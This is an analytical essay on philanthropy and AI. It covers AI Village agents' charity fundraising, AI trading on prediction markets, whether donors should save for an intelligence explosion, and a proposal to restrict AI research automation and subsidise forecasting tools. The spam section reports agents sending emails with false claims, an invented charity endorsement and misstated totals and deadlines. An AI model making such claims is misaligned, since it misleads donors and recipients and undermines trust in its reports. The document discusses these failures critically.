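AI Digest doesn't appear to have published a separate budget for either campaign, but other figures allow rough estimates. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, Kokotajlo (2025) put the cost of running four agents continuously at $400,000 a year, or about $46 an hour. At that rate, the 60 hours of the 2025 fundraiser cost about $2,700. In June 2026, Binksmith put the Village's computing and infrastructure costs at around $10,000 a month for more than 15 agents. If each agent costs the same, running four for three weeks would cost about $2,000.

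By these estimates, the agents raised about 70 cents for each dollar of running costs in 2025 and 25 cents in 2026, not counting the cost of the staff who maintained the system. AI Digest was paying mainly to learn about agents, so the shortfall doesn't make the Village a failure, but a charity with the same costs and results would have lost money.

One agent might be enough, since Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that single agents pursuing the Village's goals were typically about as effective as the whole group. Running one agent for a quarter of the 2025 cost, or about $700, would have left a surplus of about $1,300. But some donors would have given to charity anyway. If two-thirds of the money would otherwise have gone to equally good charities, the fundraising added only about $660, which is less than the cost of the agent.

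### Trading on forecasts

Agents can also earn money by selling things. In a 2025 contest between online shops, the Village's agents made about $200 in sales, and AI Digest records that the winner, Claude Opus 4, earned a profit of $126. Many of the customers already followed the Village.

Traders don't need an audience, because the people they trade with don't have to like or trust them. On a prediction market such as Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If a contract costs 60 cents and the event has a 70% chance of happening, the buyer can expect a profit of 10 cents before fees. AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters, and they can search hundreds of markets a week for prices that look wrong.

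In 2026, the founder of the forecasting company Preseen told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, which balances bets on some shares rising against bets on others falling so that market-wide movements largely cancel out. Alexander believes both companies but says FutureSearch's result could be luck.

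The companies reported these results themselves, but the results can be compared with what luck could produce. Someone who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million, because on average, fair bets leave a bettor with the starting amount. If the Preseen figure is accurate, either tens of thousands of people tried something similar or the system found mistaken prices. By the same rule, fair bets have up to an 80% chance of producing a 25% gain, so that result alone is weak evidence of skill.

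Neither company appears to have published an audited record of these profits. FutureSearch (2026) publishes its standings in forecasting tournaments, including one on financial questions in the third quarter of 2026, where it scored below the best human but above the second-best. This supports the claim that its system forecasts well, but doesn't show how much money it made. A company notice on the jobs site Simplify describes FutureSearch's Kalshi portfolio from February 2026 as simulated. Simulated trades can look more profitable than real ones because they don't move market prices, as large real purchases do.

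### Why the profits shrink

Suppose the 60-cent contract rises by 1 cent for every $1,000 that traders spend on it. A company that knows the true chance is 70% can keep buying until the price reaches 70 cents. Its first $1,000 brings an expected profit of about $157, but its last $1,000 brings only $7. By then it has spent $10,000, for a total expected profit of about $790. A second company with the same forecast would have to share that $790, or would get nothing if it arrived after the price had reached 70 cents.

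Many markets are also small. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* counts 2,821 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, another prediction market, that track risks such as wars and bank failures. People had traded $3.8 billion in them altogether, but only $82,000 in the median market. A company that bought a tenth of that and made an 8% profit would earn about $650.

Alexander asked Preseen's founder whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again, to more than $100 billion. The founder said no, because his system had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and others with similar systems were now competing for the rest. Stock markets can absorb far more money but have far more professional competition. An altruist who starts late should therefore not expect to repeat the early results.

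*Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026) gives another reason for caution, arguing that most events people care about are roughly as hard to predict as next month's weather, so even much more capable AI will forecast only slightly better. But a slight advantage can be enough to make money. A trader who buys a contract that pays $1 for 60 cents when the chance is 62% will often lose, yet can still profit over hundreds of similar bets if fees are low enough. The objection will be stronger if most other bettors come to use AI too.

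Traders on a prediction market profit from other traders' losses. Alexander expects AI systems to eventually compete for the chance to take money from sports fans, and he advises people not to bet against these systems. If the foundation raised money this way, it would have to ask who was losing it, because taking $100,000 from careless hedge funds is different from taking it from people with a gambling problem.

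### From profits to grants

Preseen's reported $2 million is about a thousand times what the Village's agents raised in 2025. If the founder gave away just 1% of it, the $20,000 donation would be ten times the agents' 2025 total. But Alexander doesn't report that either company has promised its profits to charity, and a system's success doesn't oblige its owner to donate.

An altruistic investor could buy part of a company whose AI agents earn money, or ask its founders to pledge a share of their profits before they know how large the profits will be. Either option looks more useful than funding better trading systems, which companies already have a strong incentive to build. A pledge could direct money to child health that would otherwise go elsewhere.

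The foundation could also trade with its own funds, but it would bear any losses. $5 million would be too much for many small prediction markets, and on the stock market the foundation would face much better-equipped traders.

### Spam and false appeals

In autumn 2025, four Claude agents in the Village tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks to promote a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits and, later, a puzzle game. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that most of the emails contained false claims. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

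The charity Heifer International rejected the benefits tool in two replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but also "validated" the tool. In later emails to other charities, this became a claim that Heifer was using the tool around the world. Claude Opus 4.1 had both the rejection and the supposed endorsement in its notes, and its written reasoning showed no plan to deceive. These emails didn't ask for donations, but an invented endorsement in a fundraising appeal could mislead donors into giving.

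The agents also sent thank-you emails that some recipients considered spam. One went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go (Downes 2026, *AI Village*).

The 2026 campaign had milder versions of these problems. In *VICTORY! We Beat the $232 Benchmark for MSF!*, Gemini 3.1 Pro announced that the agents had beaten the previous year's total, which was actually $1,984. The agents had seen only part of the 2025 results and learned of the mistake four days later. Gemini's *FINAL COUNTDOWN* (2026) gave readers an hour and a half to donate, but the campaign ran for another two weeks. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) cited unnamed "EA-aligned analysis" in favour of Doctors Without Borders. A reply warned the agents that their promotional comments might count as spam.

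Bad appeals can also cost other charities money. If an agent emails 100,000 people and 100 of them give $20 each, it raises $2,000. But if the email makes another 50 people distrust charity appeals and each cancel a $50 annual gift, charities lose $2,500 in the first year. The agent's records would show only the $2,000, so its owner might send more emails.

AI Digest's approval rule guards against this, though it probably also reduced the amount raised in 2026. An established charity could protect donors more easily by having someone check one appeal against its records and then sending the same text to everyone on its mailing list. Checking 300 different emails, each with its own claims, would take much longer.

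## The proposal to save charitable money until AI labour is cheap

Altruists can profit from AI by buying shares in AI companies and waiting, without needing agents that trade or ask for donations. In Forethought's 2026 podcast conversation *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss why large donors might do this. They present the case for spending most philanthropic money during an intelligence explosion (very rapid AI progress driven by AI systems that improve AI) and only a little before it. The conversation is informal, and the research it discusses is at an early stage.

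MacAskill and Davidson think a donor who takes such progress seriously should expect very high investment returns, plausibly 10 to 100 times the original sum, and that the market hasn't priced this in. They also expect each dollar to buy much more work once AI can fully replace human labour. Charities now grow slowly because good staff are hard to find, and AI workers would remove that limit. Donors who adapt faster than large institutions might find what Forethought calls "crazy philanthropic bargains" for a while.

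MacAskill would still fund the best opportunities available today, which he estimates at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year across all donors. According to Carol N's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Manifund, 2026), an early draft of his argument suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N thinks the share should be 30–50%.

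### A simple comparison

A donor can compare the two choices with a ratio:

value of spending later ÷ value of spending now = investment growth × fall in the cost of research × chance the money is still usable × share of the benefit still available.

The last factor accounts for good that donors can do only by spending early. For example, research on how to regulate a dangerous technology loses most of its value once governments have decided.

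| Investment growth | Fall in research costs | Chance the money is usable | Share of benefit left | Later ÷ now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 100-fold | 10-fold | 0.5 | 0.01 | 5 |

Saving does five times as much good as spending now if a tenth of the benefit remains, but only half as much if a hundredth remains, unless the investments do much better. With the numbers in the first two rows, the two options break even when 2% of the benefit remains, and nobody can estimate the remaining benefit that precisely.

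The factors also depend on each other. AI shares would probably rise most if AI advanced very fast, but a late donor would then have the least left to influence. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In the fast one, shares grow 19-fold and 1% of the benefit remains. In the slow one, shares don't grow and 19% remains. Calculating the ratio for each future and then averaging gives 0.95, so saving comes out slightly behind. Using the average growth (10-fold) and the average remaining benefit (10%) would misleadingly give the same 5-to-1 advantage as the first row.

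### How much cheaper will research become?

A tenfold fall in research costs seems cautious given how fast AI costs have fallen recently. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year, a rate that would produce a 169-fold fall in two years. In January 2025, it cost about $0.30 per question for a model to score 75% on a PhD-level science test. Less than 18 months later, another model did as well for $0.0004 per question.

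However, the work AI can do is only part of what research costs. Suppose the child health foundation wants a $100,000 study of bednet use, with $40,000 for planning and analysis and $60,000 for visits to households. If AI makes the planning and analysis 169 times cheaper, the study still costs about $60,200. The foundation's money then buys only 1.7 times as much research, and with the other numbers in the table's first row unchanged, saving does worse than spending right away (0.83). The total cost can fall tenfold only if the household visits also become much cheaper. Even desk research can have this problem. Each of GiveWell's AI reviews took 75 minutes of staff time, which was probably most of its cost.

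Estimates also vary widely depending on what they measure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier work that found a 24.5-fold annual fall on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on another. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, analysed the posted prices of 3,208 models and found that, after adjusting for quality, prices fell by about half in a year. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer models use more text to reason through each task. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed Zhu's estimated rate by two-thirds, so even the adjusted figure is uncertain.

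Commenters on Roodman and Bye's article raised two further doubts. A buyer also pays for failed attempts and for someone to check the work, and those costs may fall more slowly. AI companies have been selling at a loss, so part of the fall in prices may come from investor subsidies.

Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a new level of performance falls fastest at first, by 66% in a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. If AI has only just become able to do a job the foundation needs, waiting three months could cut a $3,000 bill to about $1,000. This is a good reason to postpone some purchases briefly, but a weak reason to hold back most of a budget for years.

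The price of AI labour might even rise during an intelligence explosion. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, demand for AI chips already exceeds supply. If AI companies could use every chip to improve their own systems, charities would have to bid against them.

### Will the money grow faster than everyone else's?

Tenfold growth in five years requires a return of 58% a year, and hundredfold growth requires 151%. A commenter on Manifund's newsletter objected that if such returns were easy to foresee, more people would already have bought the shares. Manifund replied that recent returns on companies such as Nvidia had been very high. Those returns were high, but they don't show that today's prices are too low.

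Carol N accepts that the returns could be very high but doubts that they would help. Many future donors own AI shares too, so their fortunes will grow alongside the saver's. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all the funding in a field. If the donor waits until the money grows to $10 billion, other donors may be giving $1 trillion a year by then, and the donor's share would be about 1%. If impact depends on the donor's share of funding, waiting makes the gift about 50 times less valuable.

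This assumes that the total amount of good to be done is fixed, however much people spend. If the good done instead grows with the square root of spending, so that quadrupling spending doubles it, waiting would make the donor's gift about 2.6 times less valuable. If AI also let every dollar buy ten times as much research, waiting would make the gift about 20% more valuable, but a modest risk of losing the money would cancel that gain. The argument is therefore strongest for causes with few good projects, and weaker if AI labour creates many new ones.

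A lot of new charitable money seems to be coming. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, estimates in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that the philanthropic assets connected with OpenAI and Anthropic are perhaps $400 billion. *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future* (nescio13, 2026) reports that after Anthropic's record stock market launch in November 2026, MacAskill told *The Sunday Times* to expect "a huge unlock of charitable money" in stages over the next year.

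How much of it donors will spend is less certain. Berger thinks 10% a year, or $40 billion, is plausible. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who took part in the same discussion, points out that wealthy people have tended to give only 1–1.5%, which would be $4–6 billion. If Reich's figure holds, a patient donor would face much less competition than Carol N expects.

### What waiting can lose

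A foundation that postpones buying bednets can't later save the children who died in the meantime. But other children will also need help later, so this isn't enough to show that the foundation should spend now. Suppose $5 million would prevent 100 deaths now. If it grew to $50 million and prevention still cost the same, it could prevent 1,000 deaths later, or 500 on average if there were a 50% chance of losing the money. If new donors had paid for the cheapest programmes by then and each death cost five times as much to prevent, the expected number would fall to 100, the same as from spending now. Cheap AI labour would do little to lower the cost, because most of the money pays for nets and for people to distribute them.

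The donor may also lose control of the money. A government could tax or seize it, or AI systems could take power from its owners. Carol N finds it strange to wait for stronger AI and then hand it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment, the problem of making AI do what people want. She would rather expand the charitable use of AI while people still have some control over it.

Donors' values can change as well. If a donor has a 10% chance each year of losing interest in the cause, the chance that they still want to fund it after five years is 59%. MacAskill and Davidson discuss ways for donors to bind themselves, such as irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation with a written constitution. In a later episode, Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor suggest that wealthy donors consider handing much of their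 giving to other people. Giving up control protects the cause if the donor loses interest, but it stops the donor from correcting a bad plan.

These risks multiply. If there is an 80% chance that the donor keeps control of the money, an 80% chance that they still want to give it and an 80% chance that AI can do the work they need, there is only about a 50% chance that the money will be usable.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by a commenter on Carol N's post, thinks people who expect an intelligence explosion should spend as fast as they can to make it go well. He argues that by the time they spend their savings, either people will have lost or money will be plentiful and the best chances to affect the outcome will have passed. Carol N replied that MacAskill cares less about survival alone. He thinks the future could be enormously better or worse even if humanity survives, and that donors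 may see more clearly how to influence it once the intelligence explosion has begun. A donor focused on preventing extinction therefore has more reason to spend now than one who mainly wants to improve the future once that danger has passed.

Reich also thinks that expecting very powerful AI is a reason to spend soon, because fewer causes will need charity in 10 or 20 years if AI has brought material abundance by then.

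MacAskill and Davidson consider the case for waiting much weaker for small donors. A likely reason is that large donors run out of good projects sooner. Someone with $5,000 to give won't run out of them, so they gain less by waiting for AI to create more.

### Leaving research to future AI

The argument for postponing donations also applies to research, since AI may soon do research better and for almost nothing. In Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), Finnveden calls this one of the best arguments against studying many questions about AI now. He replies that AI may cause a problem before it can answer the questions about it. Forethought's case for protective tools also depends on which comes first.

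The reply applies to ordinary grants too. Suppose a $20,000 analysis would make the foundation's $5 million a year do 2% more good, a gain worth $100,000 a year. If AI could do the analysis for free in two years, waiting would save $20,000 but lose $200,000 of that gain. Waiting makes more sense for a question that no decision depends on yet.

Data collection is harder to postpone. An AI system in 2030 may analyse a bednet survey very well, but it can't go back to 2027 to ask families where they slept. The foundation could collect the data now and leave the more difficult analysis for later.

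Trust also takes time to build, so Finnveden argues that an institution people will need to rely on in a few years should start earning a reputation now. He also sees an opportunity while people don't know which positions AI will support in current controversies. They may agree in advance to give weight to a reliable method, but they will have a reason to reject it once it contradicts them.

In *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write that the challenges they foresee "cannot always be delegated to future AI systems", because some arise before AI can help and for others the opportunity to act closes early. In the conversation with Davidson, MacAskill worries that his own case for saving could fail for a similar reason. Learning to give away money well may require a series of real attempts, which take time however much AI labour is available. For example,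 even a foundation with a million AI analysts would have to wait two years to find out whether families kept using their bed nets for that long.

### Does AI make other charitable work pointless?

Some altruists go further and argue that AI leaves little reason to work on other causes. In the optimistic version, superintelligent AI that shares people's aims will solve problems such as malaria. Even if it does so in five years, preventing deaths before then still matters. A cure may also need political support that AI can't supply. Effective HIV drugs already exist, but cuts to American aid have taken away much of the money and staff that delivered them. In other causes, AI will help both sides, since it could make meat substitutes cheaper but also make factory farming more profitable. And if AI will solve everything, it might solve AI safety too, so the argument is no reason to choose AI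 over other causes.

The pessimistic version of the argument is that nothing else matters because AI that nobody can control will kill everyone. This is decisive only if the disaster is nearly certain. If its probability is 10%, preventing malaria over the long run keeps about 90% of its expected value. Few people think the danger of nuclear war is a reason to stop all other charitable work.

A more cautious version, the closest to the case for saving, holds that AI will change the world so unpredictably that altruists should gather resources and wait until they can see what is needed. But if nobody can tell whether AI will help or hinder a programme, the current plan may still be the best guess. A field that stops work also loses experienced people it would need later. And plans for AI safety can become obsolete as easily as plans to fight malaria.

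Predictions that one technology will transform everything deserve some caution. In 1951, Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy and conventional weapons continued to matter.

These objections don't rule out the milder claim that AI might halve a programme's value without making it useless, or that work on AI might do more good. Funders have to judge this project by project. Bednets that prevent deaths this year lose little of their value, while a programme that needs 20 years to show results could lose most of it.

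### Saving depends on steering

Saving money to spend on AI labour later helps altruistic research only if AI can do that research by the time the donor spends the money. AI reviewers of charity research still miss problems and invent sources. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Models are improving quickly, but they could become excellent at chip design before they can judge a health programme reliably, in which case a donor who waited would have access to plenty of cheap labour that couldn't do the research they wanted to fund.

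So a donor who plans to save has a reason to pay for steering now. Suppose they have $100 million and a 50% chance that AI will be able to do the research they need. If spending $5 million on steering raises that chance to 60%, the remaining $95 million has an expected value 14% higher than if they had saved the full $100 million. The spending breaks even if it raises the chance to about 53%.

MacAskill and Davidson would like to use AI researchers to speed up neglected work on biological defence, information security and AI interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), as well as in fields that need no laboratory, such as population ethics. AI labour for philosophy may be among the harder kinds to buy, because feedback in philosophy is scarce.

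According to Carol N, MacAskill thinks spending now to make later giving faster and more effective will often be better than ordinary donations or investment. Carol N partly agrees, but thinks ordinary donations already achieve much of this, because they let new organisations grow and donors learn from their mistakes. A commenter on the post adds examples of work that must start well in advance, such as growing crops under simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. If donors count all such work as preparation, the disagreement over 5% or 30–50% becomes mainly about how much useful preparation money can buy before 2030.

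### Owning shares in the industry

The investments with the highest expected returns could also give altruists a conflict of interest. Suppose a foundation holds $100 million in AI shares, and legislators propose a limit on training the most powerful models that would reduce the shares' value by 30%. If the foundation's experts support the limit, they may cost it $30 million in future grants. They might still judge the proposal honestly, but outsiders would have good reason to doubt that they had.

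Mowshowitz objects that investing in AI may speed up the problem the donor wants to solve. The size of this effect depends on which shares the donor buys. Buying new shares from an AI company gives it money for chips and staff. Buying existing shares from another investor gives the company nothing directly, though a higher share price makes it easier for the company to raise money later.

The shares could also serve as insurance for a donor worried about AI, since they would probably gain most if AI advanced fast, which is when the donor might need money most. This works only if the donor can sell in time and there are still useful things to buy. It would fail if a disaster or a new law made the shares worthless.

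A foundation could reduce the conflict by publishing its holdings, owning a broad range of companies, and letting independent managers decide when to sell. It could also keep its investment managers away from its grants and advice on AI policy. But an organisation that owns no shares can have the same conflict. If the $400 billion that Berger describes depends mostly on two AI companies, any charity hoping for some of it has a reason to want them to do well.

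### What funders are doing

Berger told the Asterisk audience in July 2026 that Coefficient Giving wanted to spend faster, partly because of the new AI wealth. The month before, it had invited proposals for preparing global health work for a world that AI may transform (Mousa 2026, *Coefficient Giving RFP*). It offered grants of under $100,000 for exploratory research, $100,000 to $1 million for new staff and small organisations, and $1 million to $10 million for larger efforts. Applications closed on 21 August.

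Much of this is the preparation that MacAskill favours. If AI finds new drugs quickly, testing, approving and distributing them may be the slow steps. Mousa lists investments that take years, such as clinical trial sites in poorer countries, regulators able to review more drugs, and health data on people whom existing records mostly leave out. The programme would also pay for early work on an institution that would bring AI's benefits to the global poor. It excluded projects that simply use AI in health, education or agriculture, which Coefficient Giving funds separately.

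American law limits how long some donors can wait. Private foundations normally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, so one that gave only 5% in total before 2030 would break the rule. Donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction and let them recommend grants later, have no annual minimum. Reich calls them "a scandal" because money can sit in them indefinitely while the firms that manage it earn fees. Berger is less worried because he believes they pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich replies that some donors leave their accounts untouched for a lifetime, despite that average.

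The OpenAI Foundation has pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026. Reich pointed out that the foundation could legally keep this pledge by putting much of the money into a donor-advised fund, where it might stay for years before reaching a charity. Berger suspected that the foundation would say its rules forbid this.

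## The proposal to restrict dangerous AI capabilities and subsidise helpful ones

Governments could both pay for helpful AI and stop companies from building dangerous AI, while donors can only do the first. In a note that Forethought published in January 2026, MacAskill proposes restricting a few dangerous capabilities and encouraging a list of helpful ones. He calls the note work in progress and doesn't plan to develop it further.

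The note discusses plans for an international AI project, in which several governments would jointly build the most advanced AI and control who else may build it. Existing plans, including some of MacAskill's own, usually reserve all the largest training runs for the project. Under such a rule, a company couldn't train a very large model, whether to forecast epidemics or to design pathogens.

### What the project would control

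MacAskill would give the project a monopoly only on training that uses more than a certain amount of compute and aims at AI that can "meaningfully automate" machine-learning research and engineering or chip design, or that can produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens.

| | Aims at AI research or another catastrophic technology | Aims at something else |
|---|---|---|
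| Above the compute threshold | Only the international project may do it | Companies may do it, perhaps with permission |
| Below the threshold | Companies may do it | Companies may do it |

He considers AI research the most worrying capability because he expects extremely fast progress once AI can fully automate it. People could then go quickly from AI they can easily control to superintelligence they may not be able to control. They would have little time to deal with all the other new technologies. A company or country with a small lead could also gain a decisive advantage.

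MacAskill thinks governments could enforce the rule because only a handful of companies can afford very large training runs. The project could audit a model's capabilities at intervals during training or place its own supervisors inside the company.

Outside the restricted area, governments would encourage AI that helps people respond to the risks of rapid progress. MacAskill lists five kinds:

- forecasting, including forecasts of which AI capabilities will arrive next
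- policy analysis and advice
- ethical deliberation, for example about whether digital minds are sentient, or about what a much larger share of voters want
- finding trades and treaties that benefit every side
- rapid teaching, so that leaders and the public can keep up with new technology and changes in world politics

He calls these "artificial wisdom" and hopes AI will become as superhuman at them as it is at chess before more general or more dangerous systems arrive. But most of the work on this list lacks the instant, certain feedback that a program gets from chess.

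### Four ways to pay

MacAskill suggests that governments use grants or subsidies, prizes, or advance market commitments, or build the tools directly. With a grant, the government pays before it knows whether the work will succeed. With a prize, it pays only for success, so developers need other funding until then. With an advance market commitment, it promises to buy access to a tool that doesn't exist yet. If nobody wants to sell the tool, the international project could build it. One reason for a temporary monopoly on AGI (artificial general intelligence), according to Forethought's companion note *An international project to develop AGI*, is that the project could then speed up uses with little commercial or military value.

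Governments have used some of these methods for related capabilities. In August 2025, DARPA, the American military's research agency, awarded $8.5 million to three teams whose AI systems found and repaired software flaws. Skill at finding flaws also helps attackers, so it made sense to reward repairs too. In November 2025, an American executive order launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to build AI for scientific research. Its priorities include biotechnology and semiconductors, so parts of it could fall within the area MacAskill wants to restrict. Neither scheme targets the five abilities on his list.

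### An advance market commitment for a forecasting tool

In the best-known advance market commitment, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2009 for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers received extra money for early doses and agreed to keep supplying the vaccines at a low price. The vaccines were already close to ready, so the money mainly encouraged companies to build enough production capacity.

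MacAskill suggests promising to pay for AI with certain capabilities, perhaps measured on benchmarks, but doesn't work through an example. One possible target is predicting what a programme would change, which is the child health foundation's hardest forecasting problem.

Several aid ministries could promise $40 million for a tool that predicts the effects of health programmes. They would set a three-year deadline and put the money in a separate account so that a new government couldn't easily cancel the promise.

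An independent examiner would then collect 400 yes-or-no questions from randomised trials that haven't reported results yet. One might be whether payments for vaccination will raise attendance by at least 5 percentage points. Developers' tools and a panel of human specialists would answer the questions before the results came out.

A tool would pass if its average Brier score beat the panel's by at least 0.02. If the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 400 questions has a standard error of

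0.2 ÷ √400 = 0.01.

A tool no better than the panel would then pass by luck about 2% of the time, and a tool that was really 0.04 better would pass about 98% of the time. With only 100 questions, the chance of a lucky pass would rise to 16%. The examiner would also have to limit entries, because if ten tools no better than the panel entered, there would be about a 21% chance that at least one passed by luck, assuming their results were independent.

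The ministries would pay $10 million when a tool passed and the other $30 million as their staff used it, at $30 for each of the first million forecasts. This would give the developer a reason to make the tool easy to use. The office requesting each of these forecasts would add $5 from its own budget, which would discourage pointless requests.

A developer who has to spend $12 million for a 50% chance of passing can expect $20 million in payments if nobody else enters and the ministries use the tool fully. If developers who pass share the payments, each can expect $15 million when two enter and $11.7 million when three enter. Because $11.7 million is less than the $12 million cost, the offer is large enough for only two serious attempts.

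The ministries should also estimate when the tool would have arrived without the commitment. If the commitment shortens the wait from 18 months to 12, they will have paid $40 million to get the tool six months sooner, or about $6.7 million a month. They would gain even less from a commitment to buy ordinary short-range forecasts, which AI already makes about as well as the best human forecasters.

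### Why not ban all large training runs?

MacAskill mainly objects to a blanket ban because it would take away tools leaders need. During an intelligence explosion, AI would improve much faster than people's ability to think. Better forecasts and advice could help leaders keep up for longer and make better early decisions. He thinks this benefit could justify accepting slightly more risk from dangerous capabilities.

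Whether it does depends on how much the advice helps. Suppose a blanket ban leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe, and permitting helpful models adds 1 percentage point because some turn out to be dangerous. Permitting them is still safer than the ban if better decisions then cut the total risk by more than about 9%. A cut of a fifth would lower it to 8.8%, but a cut of a twentieth would lower it only to 10.45%. MacAskill doesn't estimate the added risk or the benefit.

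He also expects companies to accept a narrow restriction more readily, because they could continue most of their advanced research and profit from it. With subsidies and a chance to buy shares in the international project, they might be better off than they are now.

His other argument is that countries outside the project would have less reason to race. They would have advanced AI of many kinds, and as it made them richer and their leaders wiser, they would have more to lose from a conflict. Some tools, such as AI that is good at finding mutually beneficial treaties, would help both the United States and a rival if both had them.

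The argument about racing is the weakest of these, because countries outside the project would still lack the one capability that MacAskill thinks could make a small lead decisive. His companion note favours a project run by a coalition of democratic countries, with no single country controlling superintelligence. China would probably be outside that coalition, and might not think that good forecasting tools make up for lacking that capability.

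### What counts as AI that does AI research?

A reader of MacAskill's note asked how anyone could clearly define AI that does AI research. A partial answer in the note is that financial fraud is illegal even though no law can list every form of it.

The comparison works for a company that sets out to automate its own research, but less well for one that sells programming tools. Machine-learning engineering consists largely of programming, so a better programming model will automate some of it whether or not the developer wants that. If this counts as "meaningful" automation, the rule covers some of the most useful products AI companies sell, and they are unlikely to accept it. If only nearly complete automation counts, companies can still train models that greatly speed up AI research.

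*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) calls for the power to cap recursive self-improvement, but defines it narrowly as AI designing its own successor "without human input". If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research could go up to ten times as fast, but this wouldn't meet the definition because people would still be contributing.

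Regulators could instead limit how companies use AI in their research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its compute. A limit on how much AI research is done by AI would let a hospital use a strong programming model while restricting the same model's work inside an AI company. It would also depend less on capability tests, which matters because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

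### A model trained for scientific judgment

Suppose a medical institute wants to train a model on the plans and results of past health trials to help the institute choose better ones. The training would exceed the compute threshold, but MacAskill's rule would allow it because its aim is medical.

The model might still be good at choosing experiments in AI research. If it weren't, an AI company could probably train it further, since Wen and colleagues needed only a few thousand examples to make GPT-4.1 much better at picking AI methods.

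MacAskill acknowledges that regulators might fail to cover every dangerous capability, and that other people might modify a permitted model to give it a prohibited capability. He accepts that these problems could be too difficult to solve.

Examiners could test for the second problem before the institute released its model. They would give a skilled team a modest budget to train the model for AI research, and give another team the same budget to train a model that anyone can already buy. If the institute's model ended up no better at AI research, releasing it would add little danger. If it ended up much better, the institute could keep the weights on its own computers and let doctors ask the model questions online.

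The rule would also have to count all the compute that went into a model. Otherwise, a company could take a permitted model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, add 10^24 operations of training in AI research, and argue that its own training was far below the threshold.

### Where to set the threshold

A compute threshold is a set number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses in training. MacAskill doesn't give a number, but he relies on the threshold being high enough to affect only a few companies.

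Recent evidence makes a suitable threshold harder to find. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses ways to slow the leading companies down. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A threshold of 10^26 would have exempted these models, even if Anthropic had trained them specifically to automate AI research.

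In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A reply pointed out that the largest Claude models may have used more, and that the important question is how much compute a dangerous capability needs. The writer guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods could match it with about a third as many. If methods improved that much every year, a similar model would need about 10^26 operations after one year and 3 × 10^25 after two, so a fixed threshold of 10^26 would soon stop covering it.

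Governments could lower the threshold as methods improve, but they would then have to supervise more companies. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has objected to a proposed safety threshold of 10^25 FLOPs because of the costs for smaller developers. He estimates that the leading models are near 10^27 FLOPs (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). His objection is weaker against MacAskill's rule if companies don't need permission, because a small developer training a malaria model could cross the threshold without breaking any law.

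Kaplan was responding to a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before post-training. But companies can improve a model a lot without changing its pretraining loss. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan warns that limiting loss alone could push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good answers, and that this could create new safety risks.

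Anthropic proposes combining tests of finished models with measures of how well the models can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to AI development. Anthropic would itself be subject to any such rules, so the independent evaluators it also proposes are especially important.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable, whatever the size of each training run. In their example, this share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The proposal fits well with MacAskill's aims because companies could use the freed compute to run forecasting and policy tools.

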